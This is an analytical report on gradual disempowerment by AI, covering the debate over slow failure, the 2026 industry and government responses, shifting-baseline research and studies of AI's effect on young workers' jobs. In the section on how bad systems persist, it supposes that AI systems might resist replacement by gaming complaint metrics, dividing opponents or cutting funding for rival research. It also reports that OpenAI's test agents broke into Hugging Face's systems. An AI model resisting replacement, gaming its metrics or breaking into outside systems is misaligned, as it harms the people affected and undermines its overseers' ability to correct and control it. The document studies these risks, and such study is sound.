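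Conflict would not necessarily lead to adaptation. Jedlička acknowledges that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that society might develop as the slow-failure stories describe for a long time before unrest broke out. He also warns against survivorship bias, judging a danger only by the cases that people survived. Societies have often recovered from the harms of new technology, but none has faced machines more capable than people.

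Differences between countries could help more. Kulveit and colleagues warn of a loss that is "global and permanent", while Jedlička expects countries to take different paths because their institutions differ. He thinks the European Union, with its stronger social security and workers' rights, may absorb the loss of jobs better than the United States. He also suggests that the Communist Party's tight control could help China limit the harm. That is less reassuring if the worry is that states will stop answering to their citizens. A country that kept people in charge and did well would give others an example to copy. But if it fell behind economically or militarily, as Christiano expects of any state that sharply slows the process, others would have a reason not to copy it.

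### Will AI spread over decades?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to have much longer to adapt than most slow-failure stories allow. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and other technologies that changed the world gradually. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan says AI will transform society "over decades."

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about the steps between a new ability and its effects. Suppose a model learns to read medical scans as well as a radiologist. Somebody has to turn it into a product, doctors have to learn to use it, and hospitals, insurers and courts have to settle who is responsible for its mistakes. Each step takes time and gives people a chance to intervene. In a guide to the essay on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they conclude that people needn't worry so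 much about how fast AI's abilities improve. They think this would hold even if AI learnt to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology.

Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that the world in 2027 would look much like 2025. Economic figures from the first part of 2026 were roughly in line with that. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they cite the journalist Derek Thompson's observations that US growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and even some jobs that seemed easy to automate were growing. These figures are evidence of slow adoption, but only weak evidence against the gradual disempowerment thesis, which doesn't predict much change in them until AI can replace most workers.

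In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect very rapid progress, disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to its development. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a period in which AI is much more advanced than today but people still control it, and they don't claim to know what happens afterward. Kulveit and colleagues are mostly concerned with what happens when institutions no longer need people. Their predictions are therefore partly about different things, and both could turn out to be right, one after the other.

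Slow institutions are also a problem for the argument that society would have time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of keeping it. They admit that reforming such institutions is much less certain than getting individuals to change their habits. An institution that takes decades to adopt a useful technology may also take decades to deal with a harmful one. Companies will spend heavily to speed up profitable adoption, but often nobody has a similar incentive to speed up the safeguards.

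### How bad systems might stay in place

Clarke gives five reasons why people might see the harm in the measured-goals story and still not reverse it.

One obstacle to adapting is short-term incentives. A police chief might suspect that her crime-prediction software is unfair to black residents. If she spends money on fixing that instead of on cutting reported crime, her figures may look worse than those of other departments, and her career may suffer. Shah wasn't sure this was a good example, because people might prefer biased software to human officers who were also biased, cost more and left crime higher. Clarke accepted that the software could sometimes be the better choice, but he worried that each such choice would set a precedent and make it harder to remove more harmful software later.

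People who profit from a system can also persuade regulators to leave it alone, which economists call regulatory capture. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators were trying to introduce new rules. People may also disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong, since whatever AI is optimising will be improving, while critics may have only a vague sense that life could be better.

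Dependence on a technology makes it harder to change course. Clarke asks what would happen if researchers found that using electricity would eventually make the future worse. He expects people would modify the grid and look for flaws in the research, but wouldn't switch the power off. Dependence on AI could also destroy the skills needed to replace it. If AI did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, universities would probably close many medical and law schools.

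Finally, the AI systems might resist. A system that has to keep complaints low would score worse if people replaced it, so it has a reason to prevent this. How it did so would depend on its abilities. Clarke thinks a limited police AI, judged on the number of complaints at the end of each day, might offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could divide its opponents or cut funding for research into better AI.

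Clarke compares this with the colonisation of New Zealand, where the Māori were the only inhabitants in 1769. Each tribe had good reason to trade land for British guns, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Trade also made the Māori richer at first. But in 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for the equivalent of about 225,000 New Zealand dollars today, which let them bring in more settlers. When British and Māori aims no longer matched, the British broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. By 1872 they had much of the control over the country's future.

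His other precedents are climate change and the adoption of farming, which may have made people less healthy for thousands of years, though historians disagree about this. He calls the precedents far from decisive and suggests that researchers also look for cases in which people escaped. In 1987, for example, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they largely succeeded, although replacing the gas in a refrigerator is much easier than replacing most of a workforce.

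The commenter who denied that these mechanisms could make a catastrophe permanent without power-seeking AI saw no reason why short-term incentives and honest disagreement, which already exist, would be much worse in hundreds of years than they are now. The commenter argued that if companies capture their regulators, the underlying problem is that the companies have bad aims, and aligning their AI wouldn't solve it. The commenter also argued that resistance by AI systems is itself a kind of power-seeking.

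On dependency, the commenter pointed out that society might be unable to give up AI but still able to fix it. Banning social media would be very hard, but changing it has been easier. For example, YouTube changed its recommendation algorithm from maximising clicks to learning from human feedback while people kept using the site.

The YouTube example is good evidence that a bad proxy can be replaced even after huge numbers of people have come to rely on it. But YouTube could make the change alone. A general who suspects that his army's AI is pursuing the wrong goal can't safely switch it off while the enemy keeps theirs running. Farming shows that even a technology with no goals of its own can become very hard to abandon. Once their numbers had grown, farmers couldn't feed themselves by hunting and gathering, and they had probably lost some of the skills. Groups that didn't farm lost land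 to groups that did. This lasted thousands of years, though it wasn't a permanent disaster, since farming eventually made modern wealth possible.

The commenter's reply about regulators works only against Christiano's story. Regulatory capture can still help bring about the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear, even if every AI system is obedient.

### How fast does the response have to be?

Clarke thought that change could be too fast or too slow for people to respond well. If it is too fast, the first warning may be the disaster itself. If it is too slow, people may ignore the warnings, as they did for decades with climate change. He was very uncertain which was worse, but suspected it was fast change, because institutions move slowly even when people are alarmed.

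An invented example shows how much depends on how fast AI use spreads and how fast people respond. Suppose companies start letting AI audit their accounts without any human check. People recognise the danger when AI does 5% of audits this way, and they can go back to human auditors until the share reaches 40%, when too few trained auditors are left. The share can double three times before it is too late. Suppose also that it takes six years to argue about the problem, pass a law and enforce it, or two years if AI speeds up the work.

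| The share doubles every | Time until it reaches 40% | Share after a six-year response | Share after a two-year response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 12 years | 14% | 7% |
| 2 years | 6 years | 40% | 10% |
| 1 year | 3 years | Well past 40% | 20% |
| 6 months | 18 months | Well past 40% | 80% |

If the share doubles every two years, a six-year response arrives just as it becomes too late to go back. If AI helps cut the response to two years, people act when the share is only 10%. But if AI also makes the share double every six months, even the two-year response comes too late. Davidson's point about AI help therefore holds only if AI speeds up the response about as much as it speeds up the change. AI could draft a law in minutes, but it can't shorten a court's notice period or make rival governments trust each other, and a company can install new software without waiting for either.

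People could also gain time by preparing. If they recognised the danger at 2.5% instead of 5%, the share could double once more before it was too late. If the profession kept enough auditors in training to allow a return from 80%, that would add another doubling. Both would be hard to arrange quickly, because it takes years to train an auditor. So some of the least demanding work probably needs to start early, even if Davidson is right that most of the work can wait. Clarke similarly suggests that researchers should describe in advance what early warnings would look like, so that institutions are ready to act on them.

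### The responses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until late August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for companies to coordinate the pace of development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. This is the kind of negative feedback that Jedlička says the stories leave out, and Davidson could point to it as evidence that a few leaders can at least start to coordinate.

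Governments have done less. New York's law on the most advanced AI models takes effect in January 2027. In September six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. That month President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Anthropic had also pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped this pledge in February, before the summer's incidents, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The short-term incentives Clarke describes influenced this decision, even though Anthropic's leaders openly worry about the danger.

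These responses are weaker evidence about slow failures than they seem. The break-in happened on known dates, had an identifiable victim, and involved a company that could check what its own agents had done. A gradual loss of influence might have none of these features. Almost everyone would also expect a company to react to a break-in, whatever they thought of the slow-failure stories. If OpenAI had done nothing, that would have been much stronger evidence against people's ability to adapt, because a sudden, visible incident is easier to respond to.

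The August pauses lasted weeks, and each company decided on its own when to end them. A slow failure would require rules that last for years after an incident has left the news, and in 2026 the lasting commitments were mostly voluntary or, in Anthropic's case, weaker than before. Still, sudden incidents can lead to measures that also help with slow problems. An auditor who checks a laboratory's security after a break-in could also record which decisions people there no longer make.

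In May 2026, before the break-in, Kapoor and Narayanan warned about this gap. They oppose most emergency restrictions on AI companies and want governments to build resilience instead, by spreading defences across society so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them. They admit that governments have been reluctant to pay for this, partly because politicians find it easier to justify restricting a few AI companies than changing the rest of society. Guarding against slow failures would take much the same patient work. Continuing to train human auditors, for instance, costs money every year, and voters may never see the disaster it prevents.

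## Could people fail to notice a slow decline?

A slow failure gives people time to act, but they can use that time only if they notice something is wrong. In the auditing example, people recognised the danger when AI did 5% of audits without a human check. They might miss it if each year looked much like the one before. Research on fish, birds and the weather suggests people do miss slow losses, while research on morality suggests they also see declines that never happened.

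### Two kinds of forgetting

In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of scientists in his field treated the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and counted losses from there. The stocks had shrunk by the time the next generation started, so that generation took a lower level as normal, and nobody added up the whole loss. Pauly called this shifting baseline syndrome. The baseline is the standard of what is normal, and when it moves as conditions change, a long decline looks small.

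Researchers found an example among people who fish for Gulf grouper, a large fish that lives off north-western Mexico. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers knew that large fish had once been common, though older people still remembered it.

The geographer Jared Diamond used a related term, creeping normality, in his 2005 book *Collapse*. It means that people accept a large change because it comes in steps too small to alarm anyone. Diamond suggested that the people of Easter Island could cut down their last tree because the forest had vanished so slowly, over decades, that nobody noticed. Other researchers have disputed his account, and some blame rats that ate the palm nuts, so the example illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it.

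*A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* distinguishes two kinds of forgetting. In generational amnesia, younger people never learn what older people saw. In personal amnesia, someone's own memory of a change doesn't match what happened. A woman of 25 who has never spoken to a person at her bank won't feel the loss of the manager her father used to ring. Her father may have forgotten how often the manager bent a rule for him.

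Generational forgetting takes decades. If Christiano is right that the whole slow failure might last only a year or two, a new generation would not have time to grow up with a lower standard. Personal forgetting can happen faster.

### The frog does notice

People often illustrate creeping normality with the false story that a frog will leap out of boiling water but sit still in slowly warming water until it dies. Al Gore used a cartoon version in his film about climate change. The zoologist Victor Hutchison called the story "definitely an urban myth" in The Philippine Star's *Are People Like Frogs?* (2007). Some nineteenth-century experimenters did report that frogs stayed put if the water warmed extremely slowly, but modern biologists say that a warming frog will leave if it can. In 2018, researchers in Brazil slowly heated 15 healthy bullfrogs in a dry container, and all 15 got out.

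Grist's *Turns out humans are not like slowly boiling frogs* quotes an 1873 account of an experiment by the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz. His frog became uneasy when the water reached 25°C, struggled to get out, and died at 42°C. Only a frog whose brain he had removed sat quietly. The intact frog is the better image for the slow-failure stories because it noticed the heat in plenty of time but couldn't escape. Kulveit and colleagues fear much the same for people who have lost their wages and their ability to strike.

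### How quickly does the unusual become normal?

If older people remember more birds than younger people do, the birds may have declined, or the older people may be romanticising their youth. Papworth and colleagues therefore argued in 2009 that a test for shifting baselines has to start with evidence of actual change. They asked people in an English village about the local birds and checked the answers against monitoring data. The results pointed to a loss of knowledge between generations, according to Imperial College London's announcement, *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge*. It also cautioned that memories can become distorted over time and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring.

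One village can't establish a general pattern. Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) still described the evidence for shifting baseline syndrome as scarce in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, though their own study added to it. Soga and Gaston (2024) reviewed 73 case studies from around the world in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* and found that younger people tended to have lower expectations of nature.

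The quality of such evidence varies a lot. *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research* reviews 84 articles on how communities use plants. About 54% contained some evidence of shifting baselines, but it was usually anecdotal. 37% contained none, and in 7% the generations had similar knowledge.

In the largest test, *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts written in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the posts about weather in each county and week, then compared the counts with how far the temperature was from that county's average for the same week in the 1980s.

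Moore and colleagues found that unusual cold in cold weeks made people post more about the weather. If the same cold returned every year, the extra posts dwindled and were gone after about five years. Extra posts about hot, humid weeks faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise. The team calculated that people judge the weather mainly against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, with the more recent of those years counting most.

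People may have adapted by buying a warmer coat or an air conditioner. To check, the researchers scored the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. These were gloomier in unusually cold weeks and in unusually hot, humid ones, and they stayed gloomier after five to ten years of the same conditions, so the weather still made people unhappy after they had stopped remarking on it.

The study has limits. Someone can stop posting about hot weather while still thinking it abnormal, because her friends have already heard about it. The results also cover only average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues think people may be less likely to get used to storms, floods and wildfires.

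A moving standard could hide a loss of human control. Suppose staff at a bank review every loan decision at first, but the share they review then falls by 3 percentage points a year. An employee judges each year's share against the average from two to eight years earlier.

| Year | Share that staff review | What she thinks is normal | Fall she sees | Fall since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 85% | 15 points | 30 points |
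| 20 | 40% | 55% | 15 points | 60 points |
| 30 | 10% | 25% | 15 points | 90 points |

She sees a fall every year, but it never looks worse than the last one, so she never has a particular reason to object now. Figures that jump around would make the decline even harder to notice. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimate to a high-emissions future, they projected that Americans would experience about a quarter of the years in this century as cooler than they expected.

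### Do yes-or-no records help?

Lake Champlain in Vermont used to freeze every winter, but according to Science News' *Why we fail to notice climate change*, it recently froze for the first time in seven years. Residents can see that without a thermometer, which raises the question of whether yes-or-no facts make slow change easier to notice than averages do.

A group that included computer scientists at Princeton tested this in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025). They showed people the history of a fictional town, either as a graph of winter temperatures or as a record of whether its lake froze each year. They made the trend equally strong in both. People who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more, according to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the group's own summary.

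The difference was moderate. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one who saw the lake record will give the higher rating about 61% of the time. The effect appeared again in further experiments with over 2,000 people in all, according to one of the researchers in PreventionWeb's *How clear and simple data visualizations bring climate crisis home*.

According to the researchers, the lake record made the warming easier to notice partly by making it look abrupt, which makes the result less reassuring. People tended to see a sudden break even though the town had warmed gradually. So a yes-or-no record, such as whether a person could still overrule a decision, may be better for alerting people to a decline than for measuring it.

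### Seeing a decline that isn't there

The Roman historian Livy complained more than 2,000 years ago that his fellow citizens had lost their morals. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) examines 177 survey questions that asked representative samples of Americans between 1949 and 2019 whether people's morality had changed. On 84% of the questions, a majority said it had got worse, and the share who said so barely changed in 70 years. Results from surveys in 59 other countries were similar.

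If morality had fallen for 70 years, people should report worse behaviour now than in the 1960s. Mastroianni and Gilbert found 107 questions about present behaviour that pollsters had asked Americans repeatedly, such as whether they had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue in the past year. More than four million people answered between 1965 and 2020. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in their answers. Strangers had also become more cooperative in laboratory games since the 1950s.

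In another experiment, 387 Americans rated how kind, honest, nice and good people were at different times, on a scale from one to seven. The average rating was 5.05 for the time forty years before the respondent's birth, 5.13 for the year of birth and 4.27 for 2021. Respondents of all ages tended to think the decline had begun around when they were born. An independent team repeated this experiment for Clearer Thinking's *Replication of a study from “The illusion of moral decline”* and gave it the highest rating for replicability.

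Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two biases combine to produce the illusion, though they say there are probably other causes. People hear mostly bad news about strangers, which makes the present look bad, and their bad memories fade faster than their good ones, which makes the past look better than it was.

Research on shifting baselines suggests an objection to Mastroianni and Gilbert's conclusion. If people's standards had fallen along with behaviour, their ratings would have stayed flat during a real decline. Mastroianni and Gilbert compare this to a city where people call the traffic heavy in both 1942 and 2022, though there is far more of it in 2022. They answer that most of their questions were about specific acts, and a mugging means the same thing in any decade. That answer works well for muggings but less well for questions such as whether people treated you with respect yesterday,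 because expectations of respect can change. Scott Alexander also questioned their argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, though he said he was very uncertain about part of his case.

### What impressions are worth

Like falling trust, complaints of decline are weak evidence if people make them whether or not things are getting worse. Suppose, taking the survey figure as a rough guide, that people complain of a decline 84% of the time when nothing has changed, and always complain when the decline is real. A reader who thought a decline was 10% likely would then raise that estimate only to about 12% on hearing complaints. People do report progress when it is plain. For example, 59% said that the treatment of African Americans had improved. Reports of improvement are stronger evidence because they are rarer.

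A lack of complaints is also weak evidence, because people stop remarking on things that still bother them. Believers in a slow failure could attribute public silence to shifting baselines, and critics could dismiss public anger as an illusion of decline, so both views risk becoming impossible to disprove. People can check which view is right against a record kept over the whole period.

| | People say things are getting worse | People say little has changed |
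|---|---|---|
| **The record shows a decline** | They are right | Their baseline has shifted |
| **The record shows no decline** | They are seeing an illusion | They are right |

To reveal a slow decline, a record has to start before it, and people have to use the old part. The Dogger Bank, a shallow area of the North Sea, has changed enormously since the early nineteenth century, and historical documents describe how. According to the paper on lynx and wolves, an official British conservation body set goals for restoring it in 2012 using data from only the previous ten years. The officials were experts and could have used the older documents, but their baseline was a sea that people had already damaged.

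### Are institutions like fish stocks?

Human control over institutions, like a fish stock, could shrink in steps that each look minor. People who grow up with automated banks and courts may not know how much control humans once had. The bank's reviews are a fair parallel to the catch of Gulf grouper.

But people who lose influence are affected directly and can complain about it, unlike fish that are caught. A tenant who can't find anyone to hear her appeal knows it straight away, whatever her parents' experience was. She can write to a newspaper, join a strike or vote. The weather study suggests a limit, since people can stay unhappy about something without talking about it. A person who feels worse may also blame the wrong cause.

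Old laws, court files and staff manuals also describe what officials used to decide, so people can learn this without having been alive at the time. Fisheries researchers, by contrast, have to reconstruct past stocks from patchy catch records and memories. But institutions write many of their own records, and a ministry that hands its decisions to software can also use that software to describe how much its staff still decide.

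Comparing countries may be the best way to notice a slow decline. A traveller who visits a country where people still answer the phones sees at once what has changed at home over twenty years. This works as long as some countries change more slowly than others. If competition pushed them all to automate together, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, only old records would show the difference.

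## How could anyone tell whether AI caused a decline?

Old records and comparisons between countries can show that something has declined, but not why. Saying that AI caused a decline means that the decline would have been smaller, or wouldn't have happened, without AI. Researchers call what would have happened without the cause the counterfactual, and they have to estimate it because nobody can observe it. A drug company does this by giving half of the patients in a trial a dummy pill. What happens to them shows roughly what would have happened to the others without the drug.

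Four obstacles make it hard to tell whether AI caused a decline. Many declines that people blame on AI began before it. Other causes, such as the pandemic, higher interest rates and remote work, arrived at about the same time. Organisations that adopted AI early were often already changing faster than the rest. And once everyone uses AI, researchers have no unaffected group for comparison.

### Trust in two groups of towns

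Suppose researchers measure trust in local councils on a scale from 0 to 100. Some towns adopt AI early to answer letters and decide on permits, while others plan to adopt it later. Trust averages 60 in both groups at the start. Two years later it is 54 in the towns that adopted AI early and 57 in the others.

Trust fell by 6 points in the early towns. It also fell by 3 points in the late towns, perhaps because taxes went up everywhere, so the researchers subtract that fall and estimate that AI lowered trust by 3 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The estimate is correct only if trust would have changed by the same amount in both groups without AI.

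Older surveys help to check this. Suppose they show that trust in the early towns was already falling one point a year faster, perhaps because those councils were short of money, which is also why they bought AI. Over two years that accounts for 2 of the 3 points, leaving 1 that AI might explain. This assumes that the old trend would have continued. If the councils' finances had recovered just as they adopted AI, the effect of AI might be the full 3 points.

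Spillover can also hide part of AI's effect. People in the late towns might read about wrongly refused permits in the next town and start to trust their own council less. If this spillover caused 2 of the 3 points lost in the late towns, then without AI trust would have fallen by 1 point there and by 3 points in the early towns (the same 1 point, plus 2 from the older trend). AI would then have caused the other 3 points lost in the early towns.

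| Step | Points blamed on AI in the early towns |
|---|---|
| Take the whole fall | 6 |
| Subtract the late towns' fall of 3 | 3 |
| Subtract 2 for the older trend | 1 |
| Add back the 2 that AI cost the late towns | 3 |

Spillover matters a lot for slow-failure stories, because competition and culture affect people who never adopt AI. If an automated hammer factory takes orders from a rival without AI, it might hire a few people while the rival dismisses many. Comparing the two companies would then suggest that AI creates jobs, even though the two together lost jobs. If AI lowered trust by 10 points in every town at once, comparing towns would show no effect.

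### Jobs for young workers

Gradual disempowerment is supposed to begin with the loss of human work. Effects on employment are also among the easier ones to look for, because companies record whom they pay every month. Even so, economists disagree about how AI has affected young people's jobs.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could take on.

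After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of 22 to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed groups ended up with 89 and the others with 110, so the exposed groups had 19% fewer. Older workers showed no comparable gap, so a general slump in the exposed occupations can't easily explain it. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

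Noahpinion's August 2025 blog post *AI and jobs, again* raises the worry that researchers who look at enough groups will always find one that is doing badly. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors can partly answer this. They singled out young workers in exposed jobs that same month, when the gap was 15%, and it has since widened in later data, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a trend can continue for many reasons, and they say their figures are descriptive and don't estimate what AI caused.

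### Did the decline start too early?

The payroll figures are harder to interpret because occupations exposed to AI did unusually well during the pandemic. In mid-2020 they were about 13 percentage points further ahead of the least exposed occupations than in 2018 and 2019, but by November 2022 that extra lead had gone. A simple return to normal would have ended there, but they fell about 17 points further. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could check this only because some of their records go back to 2018. Records that began in 2021, in the middle of the boom, would have had no pre-pandemic baseline.

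The economist David Deming thinks the timing of the decline in junior hiring is evidence against AI as the cause. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, he notes that the share of new hires going to junior workers was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. Companies also needed time to start using AI, and only 3.7% of US firms told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they used it, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. Something else must have started the decline, though AI could have kept it going.

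Interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation, since they began to rise in March 2022. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated a gap of 18 percentage points between the young workers most and least exposed to AI. That estimate barely changed when they controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, but it halved to 9 points when they controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation.

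That result is hard to interpret. The pandemic may have disrupted the education of young graduates, in which case the smaller estimate is better. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so having a degree could be part of why AI threatens someone's job. Subtracting the effect of education would then also remove some of AI's effect. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so the two estimates are best read as the ends of a range.

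### Remote work or AI?

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, attribute more of the fall in entry-level hiring to remote work than to AI. Managers may find it harder to supervise and teach beginners who work from home, which makes experienced workers more attractive. The paper covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from 2017 to 2025 in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. It gives each occupation one score for exposure to AI and another for remote work, based on how many job advertisements offered it in 2021 and 2022.

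The AI and remote-work scores are high for largely the same occupations, such as software developers, and low for others, such as electricians. Each score predicted a similar fall in the junior share of new hires when the researchers used it alone. When they used both together, the estimated effect of remote work shrank by about 16% and that of AI by about 70%. They estimate that by 2025 the junior share of new hires had fallen roughly five percentage points more for financial analysts than for construction carpenters.

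Lambert and Schindler also found that firms advertising remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted further away from beginners than similar firms that hadn't advertised them. They had no equivalent data on which firms used AI. An imprecise measure usually makes a cause look weaker than it is, so the comparison could favour remote work. They simulated the problem and concluded that the AI scores would have to be implausibly inaccurate to explain their result, but they don't rule out large effects from AI.

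Brynjolfsson and his co-authors repeated this analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, and exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They defined juniors by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler used position and job history, which may explain some of the difference. Brynjolfsson's team also found that young people's employment grew more slowly in exposed occupations even among jobs that people can't do from home. Bank tellers and receptionists, for example, have relatively high exposure to AI but must work on site.

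### No spike among graduates

If AI were shutting beginners out of work altogether, unemployment among new graduates should have risen. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. For people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree, they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers, because unemployment in this group always rises when students graduate. They also compared these graduates with older graduates and with young people without a degree.

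Fairlie and Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment, and no significant rise relative to either group. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but the rate still didn't rise significantly in 2026. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, had worried that graduates in 2026 might face their highest unemployment in years, and these figures are evidence against that.

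The survey figures count less against Brynjolfsson and his co-authors. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café still counts as employed in a survey, while the payroll records show one young programmer fewer. Fairlie and Wu also compared 2026 with the previous four years, most of which came after ChatGPT, so their baseline would already include a slow effect that began in 2023. Young people without degrees are an imperfect comparison group too, since some of them work in jobs exposed to AI, such as customer service.

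But national surveys suggest that the payroll figures exaggerate the problem. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 percentage points in the payroll data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was only about 2 points, small enough to be due to chance. ADP's payroll records overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations.

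### An accident of the calendar

These disagreements arise largely because the researchers used scores for how much AI *could* affect a job, without seeing who actually adopted it. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, did see this. They studied 5,414 multinational firms and knew when each one bought GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that helps programmers write code. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.)

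Early buyers of Copilot had been hiring more people before it existed, so a simple comparison with firms that never bought it gives contradictory answers. After late 2022, buyers' technical hiring fell by about 10% relative to the other firms, which suggests that AI reduced jobs, but their total technical staff rose by almost 7%, which suggests the opposite. Both figures partly reflect a hiring boom among the buyers in 2021.

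Raymond and Dillon avoided this problem with a natural experiment, in which something unrelated to the outcome affects who gets a treatment first. All of the firms already used another GitHub product and met GitHub's sales staff for contract reviews. Large companies find it easier to buy new software at these meetings, because their legal, security and finance teams are already involved. The firms had set their review dates before Copilot went on sale in January 2023, so a firm with a review that spring hadn't chosen the date because of its hiring plans. Firms still waiting for a review could serve as the comparison group.

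A year after its review, a firm was about 20 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and its monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole drop came from the roughly one firm in five whose decision it changed. Raymond and Dillon estimate that technical hiring at those firms fell by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones didn't change.

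Raymond and Dillon tested whether the reviews might affect hiring in some other way. Reviews before Copilot went on sale had no effect on technical hiring, and later reviews had no effect on the hiring of accountants. This is better evidence that AI has reduced jobs for beginners, at least for those who write code at large companies, than any exposure score. But they also found that wider economic changes explain at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022.

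Researchers could use the same method elsewhere, because companies and governments regularly buy new software when they review contracts. For example, if a supplier of court software added an AI system that drafts rulings, researchers could compare courts that had their reviews early with courts still waiting. But this method works best for quick effects, because no comparison group is left once every firm or court has had its review. It would miss harm that takes ten years to build up. It also misses wider effects, such as whether the beginners large firms turned away found work at smaller ones.

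### When AI makes an older cause worse

Remote work and AI may be compatible explanations. Deming thinks remote work prepared the way for AI, and Brynjolfsson and his co-authors cite research finding that firms with remote workers were later more likely to adopt it. One plausible reason is that a manager who can't sit beside a beginner has to write down each task and check the result, and a task that is written down is easier to hand to software.

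Suppose that similar firms hire the following numbers of beginners each year.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff work in the office | 100 | 95 |
| Staff work remotely | 90 | 70 |

A firm that adopts both AI and remote work hires 30 fewer beginners. AI alone would have eliminated 5 of those jobs and remote work alone 10, so the other 15 disappear only because the firm adopted both. Any percentage of the loss attributed to AI therefore depends on an arbitrary rule for dividing up those 15. We can still say that the firm would hire 20 more beginners if it gave up AI but stayed remote, and 25 more if it kept AI but brought its staff back to the office.

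Researchers need all four kinds of firm to tell whether AI caused a decline, but they have few good examples of occupations that score high on only one of the two measures, AI exposure and the ability to work from home. Bank tellers have high exposure to AI but can't work from home, while family therapists have low exposure and can. These two jobs differ in so many other ways that researchers can learn little from comparing them.

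The same reasoning applies to the objection that slow-failure stories describe old problems. Suppose a police force that already manipulates its crime figures uses AI to do so more effectively. The pressure to meet targets and the AI are both causes of the extra harm, and removing either would prevent it. Researchers can't use data to settle which is really to blame, but they can test whether AI does more harm in forces already under pressure to meet targets than in forces that weren't.

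### Drawing lots

A planned trial would avoid several of these problems. According to Raymond and Dillon, researchers can randomly choose which workers get AI, but can't usually do the same with whole firms. Governments have more control over their own offices. If an agency planned to introduce AI in 60 benefit offices over three years, it could draw lots to decide the order. Mexico did something similar in the late 1990s with its Progresa programme, when it chose at random which of about 500 poor villages would receive cash payments first.

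If a lottery decided which offices got AI first, offices already in trouble would be no more likely than others to go first. A recession or an older decline would also affect offices with and without AI about equally. Spillover would remain, but the agency could reduce it by drawing lots for whole regions, so that neighbouring offices adopted AI together. It could also leave a few regions without AI for ten years to detect slow effects. Politicians might resist this, since people in those regions would have to wait even if the AI turned out to be good.

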